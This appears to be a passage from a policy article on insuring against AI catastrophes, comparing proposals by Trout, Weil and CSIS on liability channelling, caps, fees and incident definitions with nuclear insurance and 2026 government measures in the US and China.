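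Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of such cover, and might offer none much above $500 million. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with $1.1 million for a nuclear site with one reactor. The state would probably have to persuade developers to form a mutual, or force insurers to create a joint pool.

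Firms that use AI can't repair a defective model, but they can limit the damage it causes. An accounting firm, for example, can check a sample of its tax returns or keep a second model available, and it has less reason to do so if its insurance pays for everything. Leung and colleagues conclude that insuring these firms against a model's failure creates little moral hazard, but this is true only of the defect itself. A backstop for users should therefore leave them and their insurers with a meaningful share of the loss.

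In his paper on liability, Trout proposes making developers the only companies that victims of an AI catastrophe could sue, as reactor owners are for nuclear accidents. This would simplify claims and concentrate insurers' capital, but it could also protect a hospital from lawsuits even if it had ignored a developer's warnings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that under such rules the developer can usually still recover money from others who were at fault, which would restore some of the hospital's incentive to be careful.

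### Definitions, caps and the worst outcomes

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which AI incidents would qualify for insurance. Suppose criminals use a model to find a flaw in hospital software, then shut down 200 hospitals with ransomware they bought elsewhere. This could be classed as an AI catastrophe or a cyber attack, and if the AI scheme paid more, hospitals and their insurers would have a reason to blame AI.

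The nuclear scheme largely avoids this problem because radiation comes from an identifiable plant with one responsible owner. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) reports critics' objection that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve central control, physical limits and distinct catastrophic events. It replies that it compares AI with civilian power plants, not weapons. That answers the objection about arms races, but power plants differ from AI in much the same ways. People can copy software and adapt it for purposes its developer never intended, whereas a reactor stays where its owner built it.

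Trout would define a "Critical AI Occurrence" by a combination of the money lost, the technical failure, the type of threat, and who or what was harmed. CSIS wants the law to specify a category of model failure, a loss threshold and an official who certifies the event. But in the hospital attack the model did what the criminals asked, so it did not fail. A scheme that required only a large loss from one incident, like the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' cyber design, would cover AI and cyber disasters together and avoid the question of whether a model failed.

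Another objection is that a cap on liability encourages developers to take risks. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a high cap with compulsory insurance would leave victims better off. That is true for a developer with $10 billion of assets and a $20 billion cap, because victims could collect twice what the developer's assets would cover. But for a company with $300 billion of assets, the same cap would remove most of its potential loss. Trout would therefore set the cap well above what developers are likely to be able to pay. He suggests that above about $200 billion, a higher cap would lead developers to reduce their activity rather than take more care, but he gives no measurements to support that figure.

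Some AI researchers fear that advanced systems could cause human extinction, after which no insurer could compensate anyone. Trout accepts this and treats the fee as a tax meant to change behavior beforehand. But the tax is very hard to set. If the government valued human survival at $1,000 trillion, roughly nine years of world output, a 1-in-10,000 chance would imply a fee of $100 billion for one training run. Few developers could pay that, so the fee would work much like a ban, and a direct rule against dangerous training runs would be simpler.

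The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts instead award extra damages for smaller harms that suggest a developer came close to causing an uninsurable disaster. Trout objects that courts would struggle to estimate the connection between the smaller harm and the potential disaster, and that such awards might be unconstitutional. Weil's approach has the advantage of starting from a harm that actually happened. Trout presents neither of his own proposals as a full substitute for regulation.

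### Government positions in 2026

CSIS reported that the US government had not taken a position on whether AI insurance should expand or contract. The American measures it describes mainly concern information and inspection rather than paying for losses. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring leading developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a draft federal bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also includes incident reporting. Connecticut will license up to five organizations to check AI systems in a pilot that starts in July 2027. If someone sues over a system that passed, courts can consider the result as evidence.

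A California bill, SB 813, would go further by protecting developers of certified systems from some liability. That could encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also weaken their reason to prevent harms the certifier missed.

China has come closer to public support for insurers. Guidelines issued in March 2026 call for a national risk reserve to support specialized insurance in priority technology sectors, with pilots in three regions. CSIS says the aim is to speed up the use of new technology, whereas Trout's fee would make the most dangerous models more expensive to train.
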